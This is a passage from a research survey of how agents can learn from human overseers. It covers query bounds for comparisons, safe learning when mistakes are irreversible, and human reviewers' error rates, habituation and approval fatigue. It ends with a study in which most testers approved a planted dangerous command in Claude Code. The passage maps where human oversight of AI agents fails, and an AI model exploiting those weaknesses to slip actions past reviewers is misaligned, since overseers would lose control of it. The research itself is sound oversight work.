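This is the same argument that led the minimax-regret agent to ignore option C, but Zhao and Jun apply it only partly. They require the correct order for every pair, so their agent uses 100 of its 120 answers on a near-tie. An agent that only had to keep its regret low could pick either option in that pair and lose at most 0.1.

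*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) also gives the agent a rule for when to ask. As in CAL, the active-learning method described earlier, the agent asks only if preference functions that fit the answers so far recommend different actions in the current situation. The overseer then compares two of those actions.

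### How many comparisons it takes

The bounds differ mainly in what the agent has to achieve. In the table, d measures how complicated the preferences are. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features. The last column again leaves out constants and logarithms, and for Sekhari and colleagues it also leaves out a factor that grows with the number of actions.

| Work | What the agent must achieve | Order | For d = 20, with ε and Δ at 0.1 |
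|---|---|---|---|
| Sekhari and colleagues | Low total regret over a long series of decisions | d²/Δ², and never more than one per decision | 40,000 |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | One policy within ε of the best | κd³/ε² | 800,000 × κ |
| Zhao and Jun | Correct order for every pair, in their example | d + 1/Δ² | 120 |

Sekhari and colleagues define Δ as the smallest margin, across all situations, by which the best action beats any other. A near-tie in one situation can make the guarantee useless, although a refined version counts such situations separately. In a task with several steps, the bound is multiplied by the number of steps. They also prove that the dependence on 1/Δ² is unavoidable for any method with the best possible worst-case regret. In the hardest cases, an agent using such a method has to keep asking at a constant fraction of its decisions.

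The bound from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues depends on the accuracy required and on κ, which measures how predictable the overseer's easiest answers are. When the overseer prefers A 99% of the time, the answers give the agent little information about how much better A is. κ is at least 4, and it reaches about 150 if two options can differ by 5. An earlier method's bound has κ² where this one has κ, so the improvement is a factor of 150 when κ = 150. The bound doesn't depend on near-ties, because an agent that may lose up to ε can ignore them. In a test where the agent learned to balance a pole on a cart, with simulated answers, choosing pairs by D-optimal design gave the best performance with far fewer comparisons than asking at every round.

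### Comparisons in practice

Comparisons are used today mainly to train language models. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, according to Sekhari and colleagues. Developers mostly didn't choose their questions one at a time, and in 2025 most still didn't. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most systems collect all their comparisons in a single round, from models that stay fixed during collection, and then train on them.

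Asghari and colleagues measured how much this wastes. They trained a model with nine billion parameters, updating it after every 64 answers and choosing each pair as described above. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it did as well as the usual method did with 200,000. If each comparison took 419 seconds, as it did for the long responses mentioned in the first section, this would reduce the work from 11.6 working years to a little over one. They also project that a million comparisons would match a billion with the usual method, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. They simulated the answers using a larger model trained on human feedback, drawing them from the Bradley–Terry model, so real people might be harder to learn from.

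Such projects usually pool answers from many people, so they must also decide whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, describes methods that choose both the comparison and the annotator who judges it, because some people's answers are more informative than others'. An agent with a single overseer has to put all its questions to that person.

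Twenty thousand comparisons is far fewer than the worst-case bounds would suggest for a model of this size. Even with d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, d³/ε² is 100 billion. Like the interview programs described earlier, the language model starts out with a lot of information about what people like, whereas the bounds allow for any preferences. Asghari and colleagues also used a different standard, measuring how often the simulated judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's. A model with a high win rate can still make serious errors on rare prompts, and the agent can't tell from the win rate which of its untested judgements the overseer would reject.

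## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its average loss. Suppose a robot gets 1,000 of its first million decisions wrong, and its mistakes grow with the square root of the number of decisions. After 100 million decisions it has made 10,000 mistakes, and its error rate has fallen from 0.1% to 0.01%. By the usual standard this robot learns well, because its error rate tends to zero. But if any one of those mistakes could burn down the building, a low error rate does not make the robot safe. A catastrophe here is any mistake that cannot be undone, even one as small as permanently losing a single file.

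An agent can't learn to avoid catastrophes by trial and error. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which an agent has two possible actions. In one world, the first action earns a reward of 1 every time, and the second leads to a state where the reward is zero forever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. In another world, their effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in will do badly in at least one of them, whatever its policy. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that somebody resets the agent after each attempt. Agents designed on those assumptions often try actions at random, so they eventually fall into every trap they come across.

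An overseer who knows which action is the trap can tell the agent in one answer. With more actions and more possible worlds, the number of answers the agent needs depends mostly on what it may assume about cases it hasn't asked about.

### Learners that may never be wrong

In the "knows what it knows" model (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), a learner has a list of candidate rules, one of which is right. Cases arrive one at a time, in whatever order an adversary chooses. For each case, the learner either predicts the answer or says "I don't know" and is then told the right answer. One wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure.

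In the simplest method, which uses the same test as the active-learning algorithm CAL, the agent asks whenever two rules that fit the answers so far disagree. Unlike a CAL learner, it can't stop asking once its error rate is low enough. Every answer rules out at least one rule, so an agent with N rules asks at most N − 1 questions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar owner who wants to predict whether there will be a fight, when one regular starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 regulars there are 1,048,576 possible groups of customers, but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so 379 questions are always enough.

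Sometimes N − 1 questions are also necessary. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider rules under which exactly one case differs from all the others. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations of features in the office is dangerous. An agent that treats every combination as safe will make one mistake and then know the rule. An agent that must never be wrong can need 1,048,575 questions to find the dangerous combination, even though the VC dimension of these rules is only 1.

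Allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of questions enormously. Sayedi and colleagues prove that with k mistakes allowed, (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) questions are enough for any list of N rules. For 1,048,576 rules, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Questions at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 305 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 20 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules classify a case as safe and how many as dangerous. If the smaller group has at least 1,024 rules, the learner asks for help. The answer removes at least 1,024 rules, so this can happen at most 1,024 times. Otherwise, the learner follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,024 rules remain, and the learner can avoid another mistake by asking whenever those rules disagree. With 20 mistakes allowed, the learner can always follow the majority, because each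 mistake removes at least half of the rules.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg you have to go up a floor at a time, but with two you can skip floors, because if the first breaks you still have another. An agent that faces traps is like someone with one egg, so the savings in the table apply when a wrong prediction wastes an hour, but not when it ends the deployment.

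*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives a method that asks as few questions as possible, in the worst case, for any list of possible rules and any number of allowed mistakes. The method assumes that the right rule is on the list. If the right rule instead differs from a listed one in up to m cases, then for some lists, even finite ones, any learner that asks a finite number of questions must make at least m mistakes. A single exception that the designers left out can therefore be enough to force a mistake.

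### Multiplying the chances of survival

The "knows what it knows" model treats every wrong answer as equally fatal, but most wrong actions only carry some risk. Plaut and colleagues therefore give each decision a payoff equal to the chance that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole deployment. A payoff of 0.999 at every step gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. To keep the total risk to 1% over a million steps, the average risk per step must be about one in 100 million.

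The goal is for the agent's total extra risk, compared with the overseer's, to tend to zero as T, the planned number of decisions, grows. The agent uses T to decide how cautious to be, so an agent that expects to run for ten years is more careful from the first day than one that expects to run for a week. This is how a longer deployment can have a smaller total extra risk, even though each further decision within a deployment can only add to it.

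The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life an agent can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the overseer's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers and assume that if the agent copies what the overseer did in another situation, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant the agent doesn't need to know.

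*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this assumption with spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails when the description records only size, and the two spots should count as far apart. The agent needs a reliable measure of how far a new situation is from those it has asked about, but it doesn't need the full description.

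Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if every departure from the overseer's choice were fatal, the agent would again have to predict that choice without a single error. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks ever more rarely can't do this in general, even if the overseer's policy comes from a set with a small VC dimension.

### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Even with the similarity assumption, if the share of steps at which an agent asks for help falls to zero as T grows, its worst-case chance of catastrophe rises to 1, although the overseer is perfectly safe. This is true even if the agent knows L and sees the whole list of situations in advance.

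In the proof, each situation is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. An adversary divides the range into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which action is safe there. The other action carries a risk that is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the adversary can choose the safe action in each section independently without breaking the similarity assumption. An answer about one section therefore gives the agent no information about any other.

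Suppose that T is a million, L is 1, and the agent asks 10,000 questions, or one for every hundred steps. The adversary makes 20,000 sections. The agent asks no questions in at least half of them and guesses wrong in about half of those, so it takes the risky action at about a quarter of all steps. Each risky action carries an average risk of 1 in 80,000, but over those 250,000 steps the agent's chance of survival falls to about 4%.

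If the adversary always makes twice as many sections as the agent asks questions, the result depends only on the share of steps with a question:

| Share of steps with a question | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 0.1% | Practically 100% |

The adversary has to choose an intermediate number of sections. If there are too few, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as steps, each wrong guess does so little harm that the agent has at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it is wrong every time.

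A real overseer's policy is unlikely to switch back and forth 20,000 times along a single scale. In this construction, the VC dimension of the overseer's possible policies equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as the deployment gets longer. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable overseer, but not one limited to overseers with simpler policies.

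### An agent that asks about unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm starts with a list of policies that the overseer might be following, each with a weight. At every step, it works as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the overseer what to do, whatever the situation. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and checks which action that policy recommends.
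3. It looks for the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the overseer took that same action. If even the closest one is too far away, it asks.
4. If there is one close enough, it takes the recommended action.

The random checks limit how often the agent acts differently from the overseer, and the test for unfamiliar situations limits how much harm each such action can do. Multiplying the two limits bounds the total extra risk.

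The guarantee holds when the overseer's policy comes from a set with a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the learner must always answer. This condition is demanding, and even speed limits fail it. They have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep asking about a speed in the middle of the undecided range and declare the learner's prediction wrong. The guarantee also holds for a set with a finite VC dimension if the adversary can choose only a spread-out probability distribution from which each situation is drawn at random.

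In both cases, the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question tend to zero as T grows. The agent doesn't have to see every situation in advance, or see the same one twice.

### How slowly the questions become rare

Theorists call the number of questions *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the share of steps with a question tends to zero. That share can fall extremely slowly. Plaut and colleagues' 2024 bound on the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a situation. Dividing by T gives a share of 1/T^(1/(4n+2)), which falls to 1% only when T reaches 100^(4n+2). That is 10¹² steps if n is 1, and 10⁸⁴ if n is 10.

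The 2025 sequel improves the bound to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), but the extra risk falls slightly more slowly. The table compares the two bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last two columns are for the office robot's first year, with 1,000 decisions a day.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Steps until 1%, 2024 bound | Steps until 1%, 2025 bound | Share in one year, 2024 bound | Share in one year, 2025 bound |
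|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 12% | 4% |
| 2 | 10²⁰ | 10¹² | 28% | 12% |
| 5 | 10⁴⁴ | 10²⁴ | 56% | 34% |
| 10 | 10⁸⁴ | 10⁴⁴ | 74% | 56% |

If each answer takes ten seconds, asking on 1% of steps would take the overseer less than two minutes a day, and asking on 56% would take about an hour and a half. But even with n = 1 and the better bound, the robot needs 10⁸ steps, or 274 years, to get down to 1%. The bound on risk is no more useful over short deployments. For n = 10 and one year, the main term of the 2024 bound is 0.54, and multiplying it by the logarithm of T gives a value above 1, which places no limit on a probability.

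These are upper bounds for the worst overseer and the worst sequence of situations that the assumptions allow, so a real agent might ask far fewer questions. But the omitted constants can raise that number. They include the VC or Littlestone dimension and the nth power of the distance between the most different situations the agent meets.

The number of questions grows with n because the agent needs a similar example for every situation. Dividing each of ten scales into ten parts gives 10¹⁰ cells, and an agent that needs an example in every cell has to ask ten billion questions. The number would be much smaller if real situations filled only a few of the cells, which seems likely because the features of an office are not independent. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, so that its overseer doesn't have to supply them all. They also note that an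 earlier bound for worlds without traps has the same exponent, although it limits lost reward instead of questions. The slow rate is therefore largely due to learning from similarity in many dimensions, and not only to the possibility of catastrophe.

The exponent also depends on how the designers balance safety against questions. In the sequel's main theorem, most of the questions can come from the random checks. With n = 1 and T = 10⁸, the agent makes about a million random checks but asks only on the order of 10,000 questions about unfamiliar situations. The theorem also allows fewer checks with a stricter test of similarity. At the limit of this tradeoff, the share of steps on which the agent asks is close to 1/T^(1/(n+1)), which falls to 1% at about 10²² steps for n = 10, but the bound on the extra risk hardly improves as T grows.

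The amount of computation required is a separate obstacle. The 2024 algorithm keeps a weight for every policy on its list. For a set of policies with VC dimension d, the list can have up to (41/ε)^d entries, where the accuracy ε becomes finer as T grows. This bound is about 200,000 policies for a speed limit and a one-year deployment, which a computer can handle easily. For an office with 20 features and rules that compare a weighted sum with a cutoff, the bound is around 10¹⁴⁸. The sequel also needs such a list, and Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

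The sequel's main advance is to cover agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Its agent moves through an MDP in which some states have no way back, and is compared with an overseer who starts in the same state and makes all the decisions. If the agent falls into a trap the overseer would have avoided, its regret includes everything it loses from then on. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a guarantee against catastrophe in every environment covered by their assumptions also earns nearly as much per step, on average, as the overseer. Roughly, an agent whose actions rarely change where it ends up will visit much the same states as the overseer and collect much the same rewards.

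### Agents that weigh possible worlds

A Bayesian agent can infer what an answer implies in other situations from its list of possible worlds, each with a probability, so it doesn't need a measure of similarity. Kosoy's agent and the agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) both work this way. The table compares them with the 2025 agent. For Kosoy's agent, T is roughly the number of steps ahead it takes into account.

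| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent's list must contain | The overseer's policy | The real world and the overseer's policy, among N combinations | The real world and the overseer's policy, among possibly infinitely many |
| Whose performance it approaches | The overseer's | The best policy's | At least the overseer's |
| Questions | Of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Of order T^(1/4) × N^(3/2) | A share that tends to zero at no stated rate |
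| Computing | A weight for every policy on a long list | A probability for each of the N combinations | Impractical except for very simple lists |

Kosoy's agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the overseer would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action must be safe, because Kosoy assumes that the overseer never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent lets the overseer choose the action and observes the choice. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, so that far-fetched hypotheses don't make it ask for help.

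The number of questions is limited because each one is informative. When the agent asks about an action, the probability that the overseer never takes it is at least η, and so is the probability that the overseer takes it with probability above some minimum p. Watching the overseer therefore gives the agent information of order η × p on average. The agent begins with ln N units of uncertainty, so it can ask on the order of ln N/(η × p) questions before it has nothing left to learn.

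The threshold might make the agent drop the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most about η × N. To keep this to 1% with ten hypotheses and p = 0.1, η must be 0.001, and the formula gives about 23,000 questions. With 1,000 hypotheses it gives about 6.9 million. These figures, which again omit constants, are far higher than the N − 1 questions for a learner that is told a definite right answer each time, because they allow for an overseer who takes the action in question only one time in ten. Seeing such an overseer take a different action gives the agent little evidence.

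The number of dimensions doesn't appear in Kosoy's bound, and the bound grows slowly with the length of the deployment, T. For T = 10⁸, the factor T^(1/4) is only 100. But the number of hypotheses, N, can easily cancel this advantage. With one hypothesis for each possible set of permissions in the 20-feature office, N^(3/2) is about a billion. Kosoy also requires a finite number of states, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many.

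In return, Kosoy's agent can become much better than its overseer, who only has to avoid traps and sometimes take the best action. Where every action is safe, even an overseer who acts at random meets this requirement, though an agent that always deferred to them would perform badly. Plaut and colleagues' agent is only guaranteed to approach the overseer's performance.

### Pessimism about the unprecedented

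Cohen and Hutter make much weaker assumptions about the world. Their list can include every world a computer program could simulate, and what happens next may depend on the whole history. The agent takes the most probable worlds until they account for a fixed share β of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

Planning for the worst case makes the agent avoid anything new, so it needs an overseer to show it what is worth doing. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent picks a possible world and a possible overseer at random from its current beliefs and estimates how well that overseer would do in that world. It asks if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

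Under the main safety theorem, for any event that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. This holds even if the designers can't describe the event or wouldn't recognise it. The overseer might still cause the event when the agent asks for help.

The proof uses a hypothetical copy of the real world that is identical until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until then, the two worlds produce the same observations, so the agent's belief in the copy stays at a fixed fraction c of its belief in the real world. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the worlds the agent considers. Any policy that would immediately cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another policy, or ask the overseer if no other policy is better.

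The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the probability the agent initially assigns to the real world. If w is one in a million and c is one in a hundred, guaranteeing a failure chance of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999999. Cohen and Hutter note that the overseer could increase w by making all the decisions for a while before the agent begins, though this would demand a lot of the overseer.

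The proof treats dangerous and harmless events alike. A robot pessimistic enough never to cause a fire without asking may be just as reluctant to be the first to open a particular cupboard. The agent could therefore ask a great many questions, and the theorem does not bound the number. It shows only that the probability of asking tends to zero, which would be true even if the agent asked at nearly every step for a thousand years. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but knew of none for agents in such general environments.

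Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee is also weaker than it looks. It compares the agent with an overseer who takes over from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap can still meet the guarantee, because no one could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues make this criticism of several earlier guarantees. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore depends on the theorem about unprecedented events to keep it out of traps.

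In all three approaches, the overseer chooses the action instead of approving one that the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to spot that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never carry out such a sequence themselves. An overseer who only says yes or no could approve it, so these guarantees don't apply to agents that ask for permission unless the overseer can also judge unfamiliar plans.

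## How often people answer wrongly, and what fatigue does

Most of the results so far assume an overseer who answers correctly. Real overseers misjudge, change their minds and stop reading the questions. How often this happens depends on what the agent asks and on how rarely the right answer is "no".

### Disagreement over comparisons

Errors in comparisons are fairly easy to study because researchers can show the same pair of AI outputs to several people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports comparisons of AI-written research reports by a pool of 16 experts, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. People answering at random would agree half the time, so the experts got about 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a share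 statisticians call *kappa*. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35). In 2022, the labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with each other at a similar rate, about 73% of the time.

If every pair had a right answer and each expert missed it equally often, independently of the others, agreement of 71.4% would mean that each expert is wrong about 17% of the time. But many pairs probably have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had many people compare responses to open-ended questions, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options, which suggests differences in taste more than mistakes.

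An agent with one overseer needs that overseer to be consistent, even if other people would disagree with the overseer's answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people judged 75 pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts more reversals for close pairs, but it predicts that strong preferences will rarely reverse, and these people failed to repeat theirs about a quarter of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%.

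High agreement can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test materials and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was zero because they never rejected the same pair. An overseer who approves thousands of safe actions will likewise agree with an expert almost every time, even if the overseer also approves the few dangerous ones, all of which the expert would have refused.

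### Corrections that make things worse

People also make mistakes when they take over from a robot. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The participants took control whenever they thought the robot was failing or had stopped making progress. To score each correction, the researchers trained a separate model to estimate how soon the robot could finish after a given action.

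By this estimate, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Choosing between the two actions at random would be right half the time. The robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish after an average correction as after the best possible action. For demonstrations of the whole task, the ratio was 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal.

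These figures probably exaggerate how often an overseer would answer a simple question wrongly. People mostly took over when the robot was stuck, which is when good actions are hardest to find, and they had to steer the arm with a hand controller. Some also had a different plan from the robot's, such as gripping an object from the other side, so a sensible action could get a poor score. Still, many learning methods assume that a correction shows the right action, and here that assumption would often have been wrong.

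### Little sign of tiredness in people who can stop

Answers can get worse over a long series of questions for several reasons. *Tiredness* builds up with work and goes away with rest. *Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequences, such as a prompt that is always harmless. Rest may not help an overseer who has approved the same kind of request 500 times, though a surprise might. The *rarity* of harmful cases can cause even fresh, attentive people to miss them, because they have learned that almost every case is harmless.

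The evidence that tiredness causes wrong answers is weaker than one might expect. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied about nine million answers from people doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. It followed workers who completed at least 100 batches of a task. The busiest 1% of those describing images worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

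| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The checkers also got faster, from 4.5 seconds per check to under 3.4, without becoming less accurate, so faster answers don't prove carelessness. But the workers who described images showed subtler signs of reduced effort. Their descriptions became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of these workers fell back on generic sentences that were true of almost any picture.

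Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were doing just enough to get paid. They gave 1,134 people a checking task with hidden test questions, and rejected work from anyone whose recent accuracy fell below a threshold of either 96% or 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% under either threshold. People who couldn't meet the strict threshold tended to leave instead of trying harder. Of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their own rating, 200 stopped working once the rating dropped below 96%.

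This freedom to leave makes the results hard to apply to overseers. Workers who felt tired could take a break or quit, so those still answering after 100 batches may be people who don't tire easily. An overseer whose agent is waiting for an answer is less free to stop. Hata and colleagues cite research on US Air Force personnel whose performance kept deteriorating during long mandatory shifts. Hata's workers also had reason to stay alert, since the correct answer was often "wrong" and errors could cost them money.

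Results from choice surveys are similar. In these surveys, people choose repeatedly between options such as a cheap slow train and a fast expensive one, sometimes up to twenty times. Researchers have long worried that later answers are worse, partly because a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly found that answers became more random as the survey went on. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) looked for the same effect in more surveys and found no clear decline in answer quality in any of them. But twenty questions is few compared with the dozens or hundreds of prompts that a coding agent can produce in a day.

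The largest test took place in British breast screening, where two specialists read each woman's mammogram. They normally read each batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades on the same women. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes a trial in which the second specialist read some batches in reverse, so that no woman's mammogram came near the end for both readers. If fading attention caused many missed cancers, the specialists should have found more cancers in those batches.

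Reversing the order made almost no difference. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in 2016 that, among about 1.2 million women, the detection rate was 0.88% with reversed orders and 0.87% with the usual order. This is good evidence that trained people can repeat a demanding judgement dozens of times without getting much worse. It doesn't prove that specialists never tire, because they may take breaks when they need them, and the trial was designed to detect a decline within a batch, not one over a whole day or year.

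### Why rare dangers get missed

Rarity has a much clearer effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

A simple model shows that this can happen without any loss of attention. Suppose each command gives the overseer an impression of danger, measured as a number. For safe commands the numbers are scattered around 0, and for dangerous ones around 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The overseer refuses any command whose number is above some cutoff. If a share p of commands is dangerous, and refusing a safe command is c times as bad as approving a dangerous one, the best cutoff is

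1 + ½ ln(c(1 − p)/p)

For an overseer who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible, c is 1. The results are:

| Share of commands that are dangerous | Best cutoff | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.7% | Almost none |

The overseer is equally good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones in every row. When danger is rare, most alarming impressions come from safe commands, so an overseer who only wants to be right as often as possible should ignore all but the most extreme. Giving more weight to misses fixes this. If approving a dangerous command is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the cutoff for the 1% row goes back to 1.0 and the overseer again catches 84% of the dangerous ones. However, the overseer also refuses 16% of the safe commands, which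 would make most agents very annoying to use.

Mammography shows that people can make this trade in practice. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms, of which about seven per thousand led to the discovery of a cancer. The first reader found 616 of the 698 cancers that the two readers found between them, or 88%. The true catch rate is lower, because both readers missed some cancers. First readers called back 2,928 women, nearly four without cancer for every one with it. Second readers called back another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, with between six and seven false alarms for each one.

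Specialists who read mammograms also disagree about which women to call back. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 192 readers in England. Among women who had been screened before, first readers wanted to call back 3.90% and second readers 3.61%. After further review of the cases on which the two readers disagreed, the programme called back 3.01%.

These specialists look for something about as rare as a dangerous action might be, and they catch most of it. But they have years of training and treat a miss as a disaster, and neither is true of a software user who wants to finish a job.

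### Habituation and earned trust

Habituation is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to good experience, because in both cases the reviewer approves more and checks less. If an agent's first 200 proposals were all fine, it is reasonable to spend less time on the next one.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell the two apart using records from public software projects, where people review proposed code changes before accepting them. It covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The changes didn't get smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. In the same projects, approvals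 of code written by people fell over the period.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the better explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also cut back most on comments. But better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. Their data are consistent with habituation alone or with a mixture of habituation and earned trust.

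Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the mistakes themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each work on six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements in the remaining two. In the instructions, the researchers warned the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

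Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners caught 17% of the errors and advanced programmers caught 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so they are weak evidence of how quickly trust returns. Having seen a visible failure at any earlier point made no overall difference to how often participants caught silent errors.

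Feedback may have had a longer-lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They caught 28% of silent errors before this feedback and 51% after it, though practice could explain some of the improvement. Most overseers of real agents aren't told which of their approvals were mistakes.

### Approving an agent's actions

The best-known measurement of approvals comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had traditionally asked users for permission before running many commands. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated classifier would make most of these decisions by default.

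To compare the two, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier would have allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

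People usually call this decline *approval fatigue*, the fall in attention when somebody has to approve many actions in a row. Fatigue within the session can explain why the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but not why even the early testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. They might have missed so many because dangerous prompts were very rare, because of habits from earlier work, or because they didn't care.

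The late figure is also less certain than the overall one. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, or whether the command's timing was randomized. The people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the study to justify a change to its own product. It also chose the commands, which were the kind its classifier is designed to block. The numbers may still be right, but this is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the test.

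The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code and deleting files in a test environment hurts nobody. In the model above, somebody who doesn't mind approving a dangerous command has no reason to refuse anything. A developer connected to their employer's database might read the prompt more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful than they are at work.

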